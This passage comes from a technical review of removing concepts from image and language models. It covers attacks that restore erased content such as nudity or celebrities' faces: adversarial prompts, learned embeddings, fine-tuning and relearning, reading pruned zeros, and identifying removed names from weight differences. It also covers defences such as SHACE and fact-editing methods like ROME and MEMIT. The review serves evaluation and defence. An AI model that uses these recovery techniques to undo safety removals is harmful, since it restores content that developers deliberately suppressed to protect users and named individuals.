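The output is back to its original value, although nothing passed through the zeroed weight. This is much harder in a real layer, because the same neurons feed hundreds of rows and a change that restores one row's output will alter others. But P-ESD removes only about one weight in 80,000, so a search can try many other paths through the remaining weights.

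Some of Yang and colleagues' own results also suggest that cutting connections is not the only reason pruned models resist attack. Ordinary pruning of the smallest weights also made ESD's model harder to attack, which they attribute to a general drop in the neurons' sensitivity. P-ESD did better with far fewer zeros, so choosing the right weights clearly helps. The loss also matters. When they trained the mask with concept ablation's loss, the removal of nudity held under attack in 36 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for ordinary concept ablation and 40 per cent for ESD, which sets no weights to zero.

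UCE, which prunes no weights, resisted attacks on objects as well as P-ESD did. If zeroing weights reliably blocked attacks, it's hard to see why it would work for nudity but add so little for churches.

The most direct evidence against the explanation comes from research on memorised images, training pictures that a model reproduces almost exactly. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located...* (2024) pruned the weights behind such images and reported that attacks could no longer extract them. *Finding DoRI* (2025) then used learned embeddings to recover memorised images after pruning by two such methods, one of which uses Wanda, the scoring rule that ConceptPrune borrows. Searches from 100 random starting points brought back the same picture, so the embeddings did not have to start near the image's original prompt.

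*Finding DoRI* tested whether zeroing weights keeps content from coming back, and memorised images came back anyway. The result may not carry over to concepts, because a concept covers an unlimited number of images rather than one. Neither the ConceptPrune paper nor the P-ESD paper tried learned embeddings, the strongest of the probes Lu and colleagues used. If pruned concepts resisted learned embeddings, my reading of the evidence would be wrong, and that would be easy to test.

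### What a fair comparison needs

Published results for one attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, on one concept, nudity, cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100 per cent:

| Study | Model | Unmodified | ESD | UCE | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chavhan and colleagues | 1.5 | – | 76.1% | 93.2% | 64.8% (ConceptPrune) |
| Yang and colleagues | 1.4 | – | 60% | 86% | 14% (P-ESD) |
| Deng and colleagues | SDXL | 96.8% | 85.6% | 84.7% | – |
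| *Concept Acupuncturist* | SDXL-Turbo | 36.6% | 30.8% | 30.4% | 1.4% (ConceptPrune) |
| Xiang and colleagues | 1.4 | 39.8% | 5.6% | 7.7% | – |

The detector explains part of this. Xiang and colleagues found that NudeNet often flagged censored or harmless pictures, so they used a vision-language model to check for recognisable explicit nudity instead. By that standard, even the unmodified model produced nudity only 39.8 per cent of the time.

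An attack using learned embeddings produced nudity in 3.5 per cent of the unmodified model's pictures and 46.5 per cent of the ESD model's. ESD can hardly have made the model better at generating nudity, so the rate must depend partly on how well each search for an embedding went.

*Concept Acupuncturist*, from October 2026, is the only one of these recent evaluations to include a pruning method. Adversarial prompts succeeded against ConceptPrune only 1.4 per cent of the time, but the attack was weak because the prompts came from searches on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and nobody adapted them to SDXL-Turbo or to the pruned model. Plain requests for nudity worked 88 per cent of the time on the unmodified model and 29 per cent of the time on the pruned one. Even if the two tests used different detectors, it would be odd to call the pruned model robust when plain requests succeed more often than adversarial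 prompts.

The same evaluation found other problems with ConceptPrune. On version 1.4, the pruned model still drew churches for 72 per cent of ordinary prompts, whereas Chavhan and colleagues had reported 1.9 per cent on version 1.5. On the full SDXL, pruning removed all nudity but raised FID to 259, so the model had probably lost much of its ability to draw anything else. The paper containing this evaluation proposes a competing method and may not have used the best settings for ConceptPrune. UCE also resisted attacks better than ConceptPrune on parachutes, with an attack success rate of 5.8 per cent against 12.5.

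A fair comparison of attacks would use the same original model and detector for every removal method, and would first confirm that each method had removed the concept for ordinary prompts. It would then run a separate search of the same length against each edited model, and people would check a sample of the detector's decisions. The test should also include the unmodified model, to show whether the attack works at all, and a model that never learned the concept, to show how much of the concept comes from the input itself. FID and accuracy on related concepts should be reported with the attack results, because a model that can no longer generate images properly will also fail to produce the removed concept.

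Such a comparison should also include a test without a prompt, though we can only guess how pruning would perform on it. For styles, P-ESD prunes only cross-attention, so text-free inversion would probably recover the style. ConceptPrune zeroes weights in the feed-forward layers, which should help because the model uses those layers with or without a prompt. But it chooses those weights by comparing prompts, and VisualErase remained easy to break when its training relied on prompts alone.

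## Checking whether the concept returns once others hold the weights

The tests in the previous section kept the edited weights fixed. People who download a model often train it further, for example to teach it a pet, a product or a drawing style. This can bring a removed concept back by accident (resurgence). Someone can also bring it back on purpose by training the model on examples of the concept (relearning). Even without training, someone with the weights may be able to work out what the developer removed.

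### Training on other images

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, used seven methods to remove concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained the resulting models on pictures of other things. The four tasks were to remove 100 celebrities, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), the character Iron Man, and unsafe content such as violence and self-harm. In the celebrity task, the extra training lasted 1,000 steps and used 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities. The table gives the share of images in which classifiers detected the removed content before and after the extra training. EraseDiff, which has not been discussed so far, is another fine-tuning method.

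| Method | Celebrities, before | After | Objects, before | After | Unsafe content, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% | 54.7% | 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 35.5% | – | – |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% | 31.7% | 87.6% |
| Scissorhands | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% | 40.3% | 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
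| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% | 27.5% | 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 64.9% | 67.0% |

With all five fine-tuning methods, most of the removed celebrities became recognisable again. MACE, which combines closed-form editing with training, did better, and UCE's results hardly changed.

Some of the small changes mean little because the removal had not worked in the first place. SalUn's model still drew the three objects in 83.1 per cent of images before the extra training. UCE's model still produced unsafe content 64.9 per cent of the time on prompts that Suriyakumar and colleagues had chosen for producing inappropriate images at least 70 per cent of the time in earlier tests. SDD has no figures for unsafe content because its model could no longer draw anything.

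Iron Man returned less often than the celebrities did. After the extra training, he appeared in 10 per cent of ESD's images, 37 per cent of EraseDiff's and none of UCE's. These figures are rough, since the test used only five prompts.

The new pictures didn't have to resemble the target. In the object task, a few dozen pictures of things such as trout, roses and lobsters were enough to bring cars, ships and birds back almost completely in the ESD model. However, the captions had the same form as the test prompts, "a photo of the" followed by the name of an object.

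Removed concepts can return after very little training. Ten celebrities removed with MACE began to return within 20 training steps. With ESD, concepts returned much more strongly when more of them were removed at once, but the other six methods showed no such effect.

Removed concepts occasionally appeared in images whose prompts hadn't asked for them. One model from which MACE had removed cars drew a car for the prompt "a photo of an airplane", but only after the extra training. Such unrequested appearances occurred for fewer than one in a hundred prompts with every method. That rate is a minor nuisance for cars but would be unacceptable for nudity in a service for children.

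### Golf clubs, piano keyboards and a dog

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, tested whether a removed concept returns when the edited model is trained on other subjects, some closely related to it and some not. For golf balls, these ranged from golf clubs and driving ranges to yoga mats and piano keyboards. They generated 50 pictures of each of ten subjects with Stable Diffusion 3 and used a classifier to discard any that contained a golf ball. They then trained the edited model on one subject after another. Screening the pictures is worth copying, because the model could otherwise relearn golf balls from one in the corner of a golf club picture, and the test would not show whether the concept returns without new examples.

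The table shows how often their classifiers recognised the target before and after training on all ten subjects:

| Removed concept | Unmodified model | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf balls | 98% | 0% → 54% | 1% → 11% | 0% → 15% |
| Dogs | 100% | 18% → 100% | 0% → 5% | 28% → 49% |
| Pikachu | 100% | 0% → 39% | 0% → 2% | 3% → 24% |
| Brad Pitt | 68% | 3% → 54% | 4% → 24% | 4% → 33% |
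| Van Gogh's style | 98% | 8% → 44% | 31% → 53% | – |
| Nudity | 95% | 24% → 73% | – | 16% → 70% |

UCE again held up better than ESD, but Brad Pitt still returned in about a quarter of its images, whereas almost none of the celebrities returned after UCE in the tests by Suriyakumar and colleagues. MACE did well on golf balls and badly on nudity, so a method's result on one target is weak evidence of how it will do on others.

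The experiment doesn't show how much the subject of the new pictures matters. ESD's figure for golf balls rose from 34 per cent after four subjects to 53 per cent after seven, but *The Illusion of Unlearning* describes the order of the subjects in two contradictory ways, so it is unclear whether golf clubs or piano keyboards came first.

*Erased but Recoverable*, from November 2026, fine-tuned models on pictures unrelated to the removed concept. It used DreamBooth, a popular way to teach a model one particular subject from a few photographs, with four photographs of a dog and 200 training steps. After this training, a model from which ESD had removed guns drew one for 24 per cent of the gun prompts, up from 2 per cent. With UCE, the figure rose only from 8 to 10 per cent. Nearly all the gun figures are multiples of 2 per cent, which suggests that there were 50 prompts and that UCE's rise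 was a single image.

For nudity, the same four dog photographs had the opposite effect on the ranking. UCE's rate rose from 28 to 54 per cent, passing ESD's, which rose from 44 to 50 per cent.

### Why UCE's edits often last

Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that UCE's erasure lasts because it maps the target's name directly to something more general, such as "a celebrity". MACE's closed-form edit instead changes the words around the name and leaves the name itself to LoRA training, which further training may undo more easily.

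They also tested whether UCE held up only because the extra training had missed the matrices it edits. They trained the UCE-edited models with a LoRA, with all the weights, and with only the cross-attention layers. The LoRA brought nothing back. With the other two, a face detector recognised the removed celebrities at most 0.4 per cent of the time, whether UCE had removed 5, 10 or 100 of them. Training the edited matrices directly therefore did not undo the edit.

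One likely reason is that the new pictures contain nothing that would correct the edit. Portraits of George Takei, one of the ten other celebrities, don't show the model what the name "Andrew Garfield" should map to. ESD's training may change how the model responds to names in general, in which case training on any set of named portraits would reverse part of that change.

General damage to the model could also explain the result with 100 celebrities. In the tests of SPEED, a model edited with UCE could barely draw anything after 100 celebrities were removed, and a model that damaged will not draw Andrew Garfield. Suriyakumar and colleagues, however, say they used settings that kept the models useful. The results for 5 and 10 celebrities are stronger evidence, because UCE does much less damage at that scale.

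UCE's weakness on nudity fits the explanation based on names. Many of the nudity prompts in *Erased but Recoverable* don't name the target. One asks for a painting of full-body women by a particular artist. UCE can affect such prompts only through words that overlap with "nudity", and a small change to the weights may weaken that effect. Van Gogh's style, which the prompts do name, stayed at 2 per cent after the dog training.

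### A linear model of resurgence

Suriyakumar and colleagues also analysed a much simpler diffusion model, in which the whole network is one matrix $W$ that predicts the noise in an image $x_t$ as $Wx_t$. A concept is a set of directions $C$ in the space of images. Removing it perfectly means that $W$ gives no output in those directions. Further training produces gradients that lie in another set of directions, $S$. According to their proof, the part of the gradient that falls within $C$ has a size of at least

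$$2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

Here $1-\alpha_t$ is the share of noise in the image at step $t$, and $\gamma$ measures the overlap between $S$ and $C$. If each set is a single direction and the angle between them is $\varphi$, then $\gamma = \cos^2\varphi$. At 84 degrees, nearly perpendicular, $\gamma$ is about 0.01. With a noise share of 0.25, the bound is $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.1$, so the training still pushes the weights in the removed directions.

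They conclude that any overlap between the two directions brings back some of the concept. Since two directions in a real model are almost never exactly perpendicular, some resurgence would be inevitable. A second bound concerns how far the weights move. Where the new images vary little, the loss is nearly flat, so even a small gradient can change the weights a lot.

The model is less informative than this makes it sound. Its full gradient is

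$$2\left(W\Sigma_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,I\right)$$

where $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of the noisy images. In the removed directions $W$ is zero, which leaves $-2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$ whatever the images show. The weights would therefore move even with no overlap at all, because training adds noise in every direction and the network has to learn to predict it.

Learning to predict noise in a direction is different from learning to draw a face. If the new images contain nothing in the removed directions, the network learns to treat everything in those directions as noise and clear it away. The linear model explains why further training disturbs a removal, but not why that training brings back Andrew Garfield in particular.

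### Training on examples of the concept

Relearning is a harder test. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant*, removed ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and UCE, then tried to restore them by two kinds of training. The first was DreamBooth, with examples of the removed object. The second reversed ESD's loss, so that it strengthened the prompt's effect instead of weakening it. A classifier recognised the objects in these shares of the images:

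| | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| After removal | 0.5% | 11.2% |
| After DreamBooth on examples | 47.0% | 58.3% |
| After reversed ESD training | 76.7% | 48.8% |

In a timing test on one object, cassette players, each kind of training took less than seven minutes on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. Concepts removed with UCE often stay erased after training on other subjects, but training on examples of the erased concept brought it back. DreamBooth may not need to undo UCE's edit, because it links the pictures to a new word whose keys and values the edit did not target.

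Liu and Zhang take these results as evidence that the concepts had been dormant in the model. That is plausible for ESD and UCE, given how well learned embeddings restored objects without any change to the weights. But the relearning test is weak evidence for it, since DreamBooth is designed to teach a model subjects it has never seen. After UCE had removed chain saws, DreamBooth raised their recognition rate from 0 to 98.5 per cent, well above the unmodified model's 77.3, so the example pictures must have taught the model something new.

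The reversed ESD training has a different problem, because its equations appear to take the desired predictions from the original model. If so, the edited model was only copying a model that could still draw the object. Consistent with this, training brought ESD's average to within two points of the unmodified model's, and cassette players, which Stable Diffusion draws badly, returned only to 9.8 per cent, compared with 6.8 originally.

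The results for artists' styles are mixed. Reversed training raised the average CLIP similarity for ESD from 0.09 to 0.22, the same as in the unmodified model. DreamBooth raised the average to 0.67, and the score for Caravaggio was 0.97. Images that match their captions well usually score around 0.3, so these figures probably don't measure how well the pictures match the style.

Liu and Zhang did not give the same training to a model that never learned the concept, a comparison that would have shown how much of the concept the removal left behind.

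For a developer about to publish weights, it hardly matters whether the concept was dormant or the model learned it again from scratch, because either way someone with a few pictures of it and a gaming PC can make the model draw it within minutes.

### Defences against further training

*ResAlign* (2025) takes later training into account while it removes the concept. Simulating that training step by step would be expensive, so the method approximates its result by the solution of a simpler problem, as *Erased but Recoverable* describes. In a standard form, with $\theta$ for the weights to be released, the problem is

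$$\varphi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\varphi\; L_{\text{user}}(\varphi) + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\|\varphi-\theta\|^2$$

The first term is the loss that a user would lower by training the model on their own pictures. The second keeps the solution close to the released weights, as a short training run would. The developer can then calculate how $\varphi^*$ changes with $\theta$, and adjust $\theta$ until the model fails to draw the target even after the simulated training. ResAlign does this for several kinds of training, but users may train in other ways.

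*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2025), by Gao, Pang and colleagues, aims to hinder relearning. It ties the removed concept to related concepts that the model keeps, so that training on examples of the removed concept damages the related ones. Someone who wants only the removed concept back might not mind this damage, and could probably limit it by adding pictures of the related concepts to the training set.

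*Erased but Recoverable* proposes SHACE (Stable-Head-Aware Concept Erasure), which restricts which weights the removal can change. Each attention layer consists of several heads, smaller units that work in parallel. SHACE first trains the original model on ordinary subjects, such as a cat, a backpack and a flower, and measures how much each head's output changes in direction and strength. It then freezes the weights of the 30 most stable cross-attention heads and removes the concept by training the rest with a version of ESD's loss.

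The paper argues that further training tends to preserve and reuse the stable heads, so a removal that relies on changing them will not last. Its evidence is that, after further training, the stable heads of edited models are closer to the original model than other heads are. But those heads may simply have changed less during the removal.

The table shows how often the target appeared before and after DreamBooth training on the dog. The adversarial prompts come from UnlearnDiffAtk, one of the attacks in the previous section.

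| Method | Guns, ordinary prompts | Guns, adversarial prompts | Nudity, ordinary prompts | Nudity, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% → 24% | 20% → 51% | 44% → 50% | 76% → 91% |
| UCE | 8% → 10% | 36% → 48% | 28% → 54% | 86% → 89% |
| ResAlign | 4% → 8% | 36% → 56% | 12% → 14% | 38% → 38% |
| SHACE | 0% → 6% | 10% → 16% | 2% → 6% | 14% → 26% |

SHACE has the lowest rates after training in every column. ResAlign's rates for nudity rose less, but they started higher. SHACE also remained effective after two kinds of training that were not used to choose the heads, and after 600 steps instead of 200. Its models learned the dog about as well as an unedited model did, so they had not become harder to train in general.

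Freezing heads clearly helps, but choosing the right ones seems to matter much less than the paper suggests. These are the results for guns with different choices:

| Heads frozen during removal | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 34% | 4% → 44% |
| The 30 most stable | 0% → 6% | 10% → 16% |
| 30 at random | 2% → 4% | 34% → 42% |
| The 30 least stable | 0% → 4% | 28% → 38% |

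On ordinary prompts, any 30 heads worked about equally well. The stable heads did better against adversarial prompts, but they had most of that advantage before the dog training. The rise after that training was 6 points with the most stable heads, 8 with random ones and 10 with the least stable. A developer could therefore try freezing random heads first and skip the ranking, which would have to be repeated for every new base model.

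These tests also used mild training, with only four photographs and 200 to 600 steps. Training on 250 pictures for 1,000 steps undid ESD's celebrity removal, and nobody has reported how SHACE performs under those conditions. The tests did not include meta-unlearning or training on examples of the target. *Erased but Recoverable* acknowledges that SHACE, like other methods that change a model's weights, offers no general guarantee against relearning.

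### What further training might do to a pruned model

None of these four studies of further training tested ConceptPrune or P-ESD. The closest method they include is Scissorhands, which also overwrites the concept's weights. It did badly, but its retraining stage may be the cause.

There is no reason to expect that a weight will stay at zero just because pruning put it there. In a layer with output $y = Wh$, the gradient for one weight is

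$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\,h_j$$

The weight's own value does not appear on the right-hand side, so training can change a zeroed weight as easily as any other. The developer can reapply the mask after each training step to keep the weights at zero, but someone who has downloaded the model has no reason to.

The formula also suggests that a pruned model would resist resurgence better than it resists relearning. The gradient is proportional to $h_j$, the activation of the neuron that feeds the weight, and ConceptPrune removes weights whose neurons fire strongly for the target. Training on examples of the target would therefore produce large gradients for the weights that pruning removed, while training on pictures of a dog would usually produce smaller ones.

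Whether the concept returns also depends on the kind of training. Many LoRAs change only the attention layers, which would leave ConceptPrune's zeros in the feed-forward layers untouched. The concept could still return through other weights, as in the three-weight example, where changing one input made up for the zero. Running the tests of Suriyakumar and colleagues on a pruned model would answer most of these questions and require little beyond existing code.

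### What the zeros give away

Trained weights are almost never exactly zero, so the zeros in a pruned model show where the removed concept was stored and can help someone restore it. Zhang, Ding and colleagues demonstrated this in 2026 on models pruned with ConceptPrune. Their method took about seven minutes and needed no training or example pictures. It raised the average accuracy on twelve kinds of removed object from 8 to 54 per cent, compared with 93 per cent in the unmodified model.

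The results varied widely between objects. The figure for parachutes rose from 6 to 71 per cent, but for French horns it rose only from 2 to 26 per cent. For five artists' styles, average CLIP similarity rose from 0.25 to 0.30, close to the original 0.31. Nudity recovered much less. On the I2P prompts, detections rose from 74 to 118, compared with 461 for the unmodified model.

Accuracy on the retained objects also rose, from 80 to 91 per cent. This supports the view that ConceptPrune removes weights that other concepts depend on, since restoring an approximation of those weights repaired most of the damage.

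Zhang, Ding and colleagues also tried storing the pruned model's weights with four bits each, as people often do to save memory. This can bring removed knowledge back in language models, but here average accuracy rose only from 8 to 12 per cent. Nearly all the rise came from French horns, where accuracy went from 2 to 36 per cent. Compressing a pruned model therefore seems fairly safe, but the compressed version is worth testing too.

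Nobody needs this attack for Stable Diffusion, because anyone can undo the pruning with the original weights, which are public. The attack matters to a company that publishes a pruned model but keeps the original secret, because the company might otherwise assume the concept is permanently removed.

### Filling the gaps with random values

Zhang, Ding and colleagues recommend replacing the zeros with small random numbers drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. Too wide a spread interferes with the images the model generates, but with a very narrow one the numbers cluster around zero and stand out almost as clearly as zeros would.

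Let $\alpha$ be the share of weights that the developer altered, $\sigma_M$ the standard deviation of the random values and $\sigma_U$ that of the untouched weights, which are also roughly normal. For a weight very close to zero, the chance that the developer altered it is

$$p = \frac{\alpha/\sigma_M}{\alpha/\sigma_M + (1-\alpha)/\sigma_U}$$

This follows from Bayes' rule and the fact that the density of a normal distribution at its centre is proportional to $1/\sigma$, so a distribution that is ten times narrower has ten times as many of its values near zero.

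Suppose that $\sigma_U = 0.03$. The first column of results assumes that the developer altered 0.1 per cent of the weights, which is close to ConceptPrune's share of the whole model:

| Spread of the random values, $\sigma_M$ | Chance that a near-zero weight was altered, if 0.1% were | The same, if 3% were |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.003 | 1% | 24% |
| 0.00003 | 50% | 97% |

With $\sigma_M = 0.003$, a near-zero weight picked from the whole model has only a 1 per cent chance of being one that was altered. But ConceptPrune prunes only the second matrix of each feed-forward layer, where it can remove close to 3 per cent of the weights. An attacker who knows or guesses the method would search only those matrices, where the chance would be as high as 24 per cent. A developer should therefore calculate $\alpha$ for the layers that the method changes, not for the whole model.

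If the random values have the same spread as the untouched weights, a value near zero does not reveal that a weight was pruned, and $p$ equals $\alpha$. But random values of that size may harm the model. Zhang, Ding and colleagues put random values in place of the pruned weights in a model from which they had removed golf balls, and varied $\sigma_M$ from 0.001 to about 0.3. Small values did not bring golf balls back and left the other objects as recognisable as before, but large values made the whole model worse.

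This experiment shows that the filling need not harm the model or undo the removal. However, it covers only one concept and doesn't measure whether the filling stops the attack, which is its purpose. The formula also treats each weight separately. ConceptPrune removes a limited number of weights from each row and favours certain neurons, so the altered weights may form a pattern that an attacker could find even if no single value looks unusual.

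### Finding out what the developer removed

The random values also don't protect against someone who has the original weights, because subtracting one model from the other shows every change. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) used such differences to identify the removed concepts. Its program, TRACER, compares the edited model with the public original and searches a long list of words for those that best account for the changes. It takes seconds, generates no images and requires no information about which removal method the developer used.

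The task was to name every removed object and no others, without knowing how many there were. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, TRACER did this in 98.5 per cent of cases for ConceptPrune, 98 per cent for ESD and 100 per cent for UCE, averaged over different numbers of removed objects. Pruning therefore reveals the removed objects no more than the other methods do when the original model is available. TRACER also succeeded in nearly every test on Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and two video models.

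Comparing pictures from the two models is a simpler way to look for the missing concept, and it often works when only one has been removed. It found the right object for 82 per cent of ESD models and 92 per cent of UCE models. When five objects had been removed, it found only 16 per cent of them for ESD and 37 per cent for UCE, while TRACER found them all.

Somebody who has the original model can already generate whatever the developer removed, so TRACER gives them no new pictures, but it can reveal which names were removed. If private individuals have asked a company to remove their faces, publishing the edited model could disclose who they are to anyone who wants to harass them. The search only finds names on its list of candidates, which protects people nobody would think to include but does little for someone whose name an attacker already suspects.

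## The same choice in language models

A language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers can remove a concept from it by pruning, editing or fine-tuning, as they can with an image model, but it is harder to specify what to remove. A model's knowledge of Harry Potter consists of many separate facts about the characters, plots and author, and users can ask for each fact in many ways. Some targets, such as writing computer code, are skills rather than sets of facts.

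Checking whether a removal has worked is also harder in language models. A classifier can check a picture for Pikachu, but no such tool exists for knowledge, so researchers ask the model questions and count the right answers. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for removing knowledge from language models, points out that methods that change the weights rely on the assumption that these answers are enough to show what knowledge is left. On four-option questions, a model that knows nothing still gets about 25 per cent right by guessing.

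### Pruning the neurons behind a skill

Selective pruning resembles ConceptPrune but removes whole neurons instead of single weights. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, run the model on text it should forget and text it should keep, and record each neuron's activation $z$. The neuron's score is

$$\frac{\text{average } |z| \text{ on text to forget}}{\text{average } |z| \text{ on text to keep} + \epsilon}$$

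where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.2 on other text scores 3. One that averages 1.5 on both scores 1, so it stays longer, even though it is more active on code.

Each round removes the 2 per cent of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores, by zeroing the weights into and out of them. The program then recalculates the scores, because other neurons can take over the function of those removed. After 50 rounds no feed-forward neurons would be left, so the developer has to decide when to stop.

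Pochinkov and Schoots removed coding ability from OPT-6.7B, Meta's 6.7-billion-parameter model, while trying to keep its performance on the Pile, a large collection of general text. When accuracy at predicting the next token of code had fallen by about 80 per cent, accuracy on the Pile had fallen by 20 per cent. When they stopped at a 5 per cent loss on the Pile, accuracy on code had fallen by only about 35 per cent. They also measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. When perplexity on code rose 64-fold, it doubled on the Pile, which is a lot of damage for a general-purpose model.

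Closely related skills were harder to separate, as with dog breeds in image models. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages worked less well than removing code while keeping ordinary text.

Pruning also cut the share of toxic comments generated by GPT-2 Large, from 3.5 to 0.3 per cent, and raised perplexity by 0.5. In earlier work, task vectors had cut the share from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent with the same rise in perplexity. Each percentage comes from about 1,000 generated comments, so pruning left about three toxic comments and task vectors about eight, which is too few to rank the methods.

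Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that pruning is more likely than other methods to remove a behaviour rather than just hide it. Because of the cost, they did not retrain the pruned models to test this.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, did retrain pruned models, though much smaller ones. Their models label the names in a text as people, places and so on. The researchers ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, set the top half to zero, and trained the model on the same labelling task again. DistilBERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after pruning and recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data.

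The concept had partly moved to other neurons. Before pruning, the last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names, but after retraining, a layer closer to the middle did. One neuron that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" also came to respond to "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

These results show that a pruned model can relearn a concept, but not that the concept remained after pruning. The training data contained thousands of labelled place names, and the original fine-tuning had taken only three passes. The method also didn't always find the neurons that mattered most. In DistilGPT2, removing the half it ranked highest lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, whereas removing a random half lowered it to 0.219.

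### Editing one fact, then thousands

ROME (rank-one model editing) changes a single fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts. They added noise to the embedding of a subject such as "Space Needle", so that the model was no longer likely to answer "Seattle". Then they restored one intermediate result at a time to see which brought the answer back. Apart from the layers just before the answer, the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name had the most effect, mainly through their feed-forward part.

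ROME therefore treats the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, $W$, as a lookup table. The key $k_*$ is the layer's activations at the end of "Space Needle", averaged over several short texts. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the program searches by gradient descent for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". It then calculates a new matrix that gives this output for this key and disturbs other keys as little as possible:

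$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ describes which keys are common in ordinary text, and comes from a sample of Wikipedia. Multiplying the formula by $k_*$ cancels the fraction and leaves exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$(v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

If the fraction is 0.3 for another Seattle landmark, that landmark gets 30 per cent of the push towards Paris. The same kind of spillover occurs when an edit to "cat" shifts "tiger" in an image model.

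In tests with false facts, ROME and ordinary fine-tuning both made GPT-2 XL prefer the new answer to the old one essentially every time. With rephrased prompts, ROME succeeded 96.4 per cent of the time and fine-tuning 87.9 per cent. For neighbouring subjects that should have kept the old answer, the model preferred that answer in 78.1 per cent of cases before any edit, 75.4 per cent after ROME and 40.4 per cent after fine-tuning.

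ROME changes a fact in only one direction. After an edit that places the Space Needle in another city, the model may still name it when someone asks for a famous landmark in Seattle.

MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, collect the keys of all the facts in a matrix $K$ and the differences between the desired and current outputs in a matrix $R$, and calculate the change to the weights as

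$$\Delta = RK^\top(C_0 + KK^\top)^{-1}$$

MEMIT's update is a least-squares solution like UCE's, but it uses $C_0$, a statistic of ordinary text, instead of a list of protected concepts. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference from ROME is that MEMIT can approximate the new output instead of matching it exactly, which makes large batches of edits possible. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers.

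After MEMIT made 10,000 edits to the model GPT-J in one batch, the new answers were correct 96.7 per cent of the time, and accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6 per cent, compared with 27.0 before editing. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row reduced accuracy on unrelated facts to 0.9 per cent. MEMIT also needs to make its edits together to preserve accuracy. When *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used it to edit one fact after another, accuracy on neighbouring facts declined steadily.

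### Recovering "deleted" facts

ROME and MEMIT replace one answer with another. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) tried to delete facts from GPT-J by using these methods to make it reply with a meaningless word. They then attacked the edited model in two ways and counted an attack as successful if the old answer was among the attack's 20 candidate answers.

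One attack, which needs access to the weights, converts the intermediate result after each layer into a list of likely next words and collects candidate answers from these lists. The old answer often rose to the top of the list in the middle layers and disappeared only at the end. After a ROME edit, this attack recovered 38 per cent of the deleted facts, and 18 per cent when limited to a single candidate. The other attack only rephrases the question and samples several answers, and it recovered 29 per cent. MEMIT did worse than ROME, with up to 89 per cent of facts recovered on one of the two datasets.

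The 29 per cent may include lucky guesses. The facts came from a dataset with an average of about 60 possible answers for each type of question, so 20 attempts could sometimes include the right one even if the model had lost the fact. Patil and colleagues did not run the attack on a model that had never known the facts. Guessing is a much less plausible explanation for the 18 per cent success rate with one attempt.

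They also tried editing the model so that its intermediate layers no longer favoured any particular word. This cut the success rate of attacks on those layers to about 2 per cent, but rephrasing still worked 28 per cent of the time. More aggressive edits made rephrasing less successful but lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by about 28 points.

### Erasing a concept instead of its facts

Deleting Harry Potter with ROME or MEMIT would mean listing every fact about him. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) presents PISCES, a method that looks for the concept itself in the weights. Each feed-forward neuron adds its own fixed vector to the layer's output when it fires. PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder to split these vectors into features and selects those that promote words such as "Hogwarts", and a person checks the selection.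 PISCES then gives these features a negative value in the neurons that express them most strongly, and rebuilds those neurons' vectors.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed eleven concepts, including guns, golf and uranium, from Google's Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Another language model marked the answers to open questions about each target and about similar subjects. They also trained the edited models on text about the target from which they had removed anything that answered the test questions. The comparison includes AlphaEdit, which restricts MEMIT's changes to directions perpendicular to preserved knowledge, as *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) explains. It also includes two fine-tuning methods: ELM, which trains a LoRA, and RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activations on text about the target. All figures are percentages of the unedited model's score:

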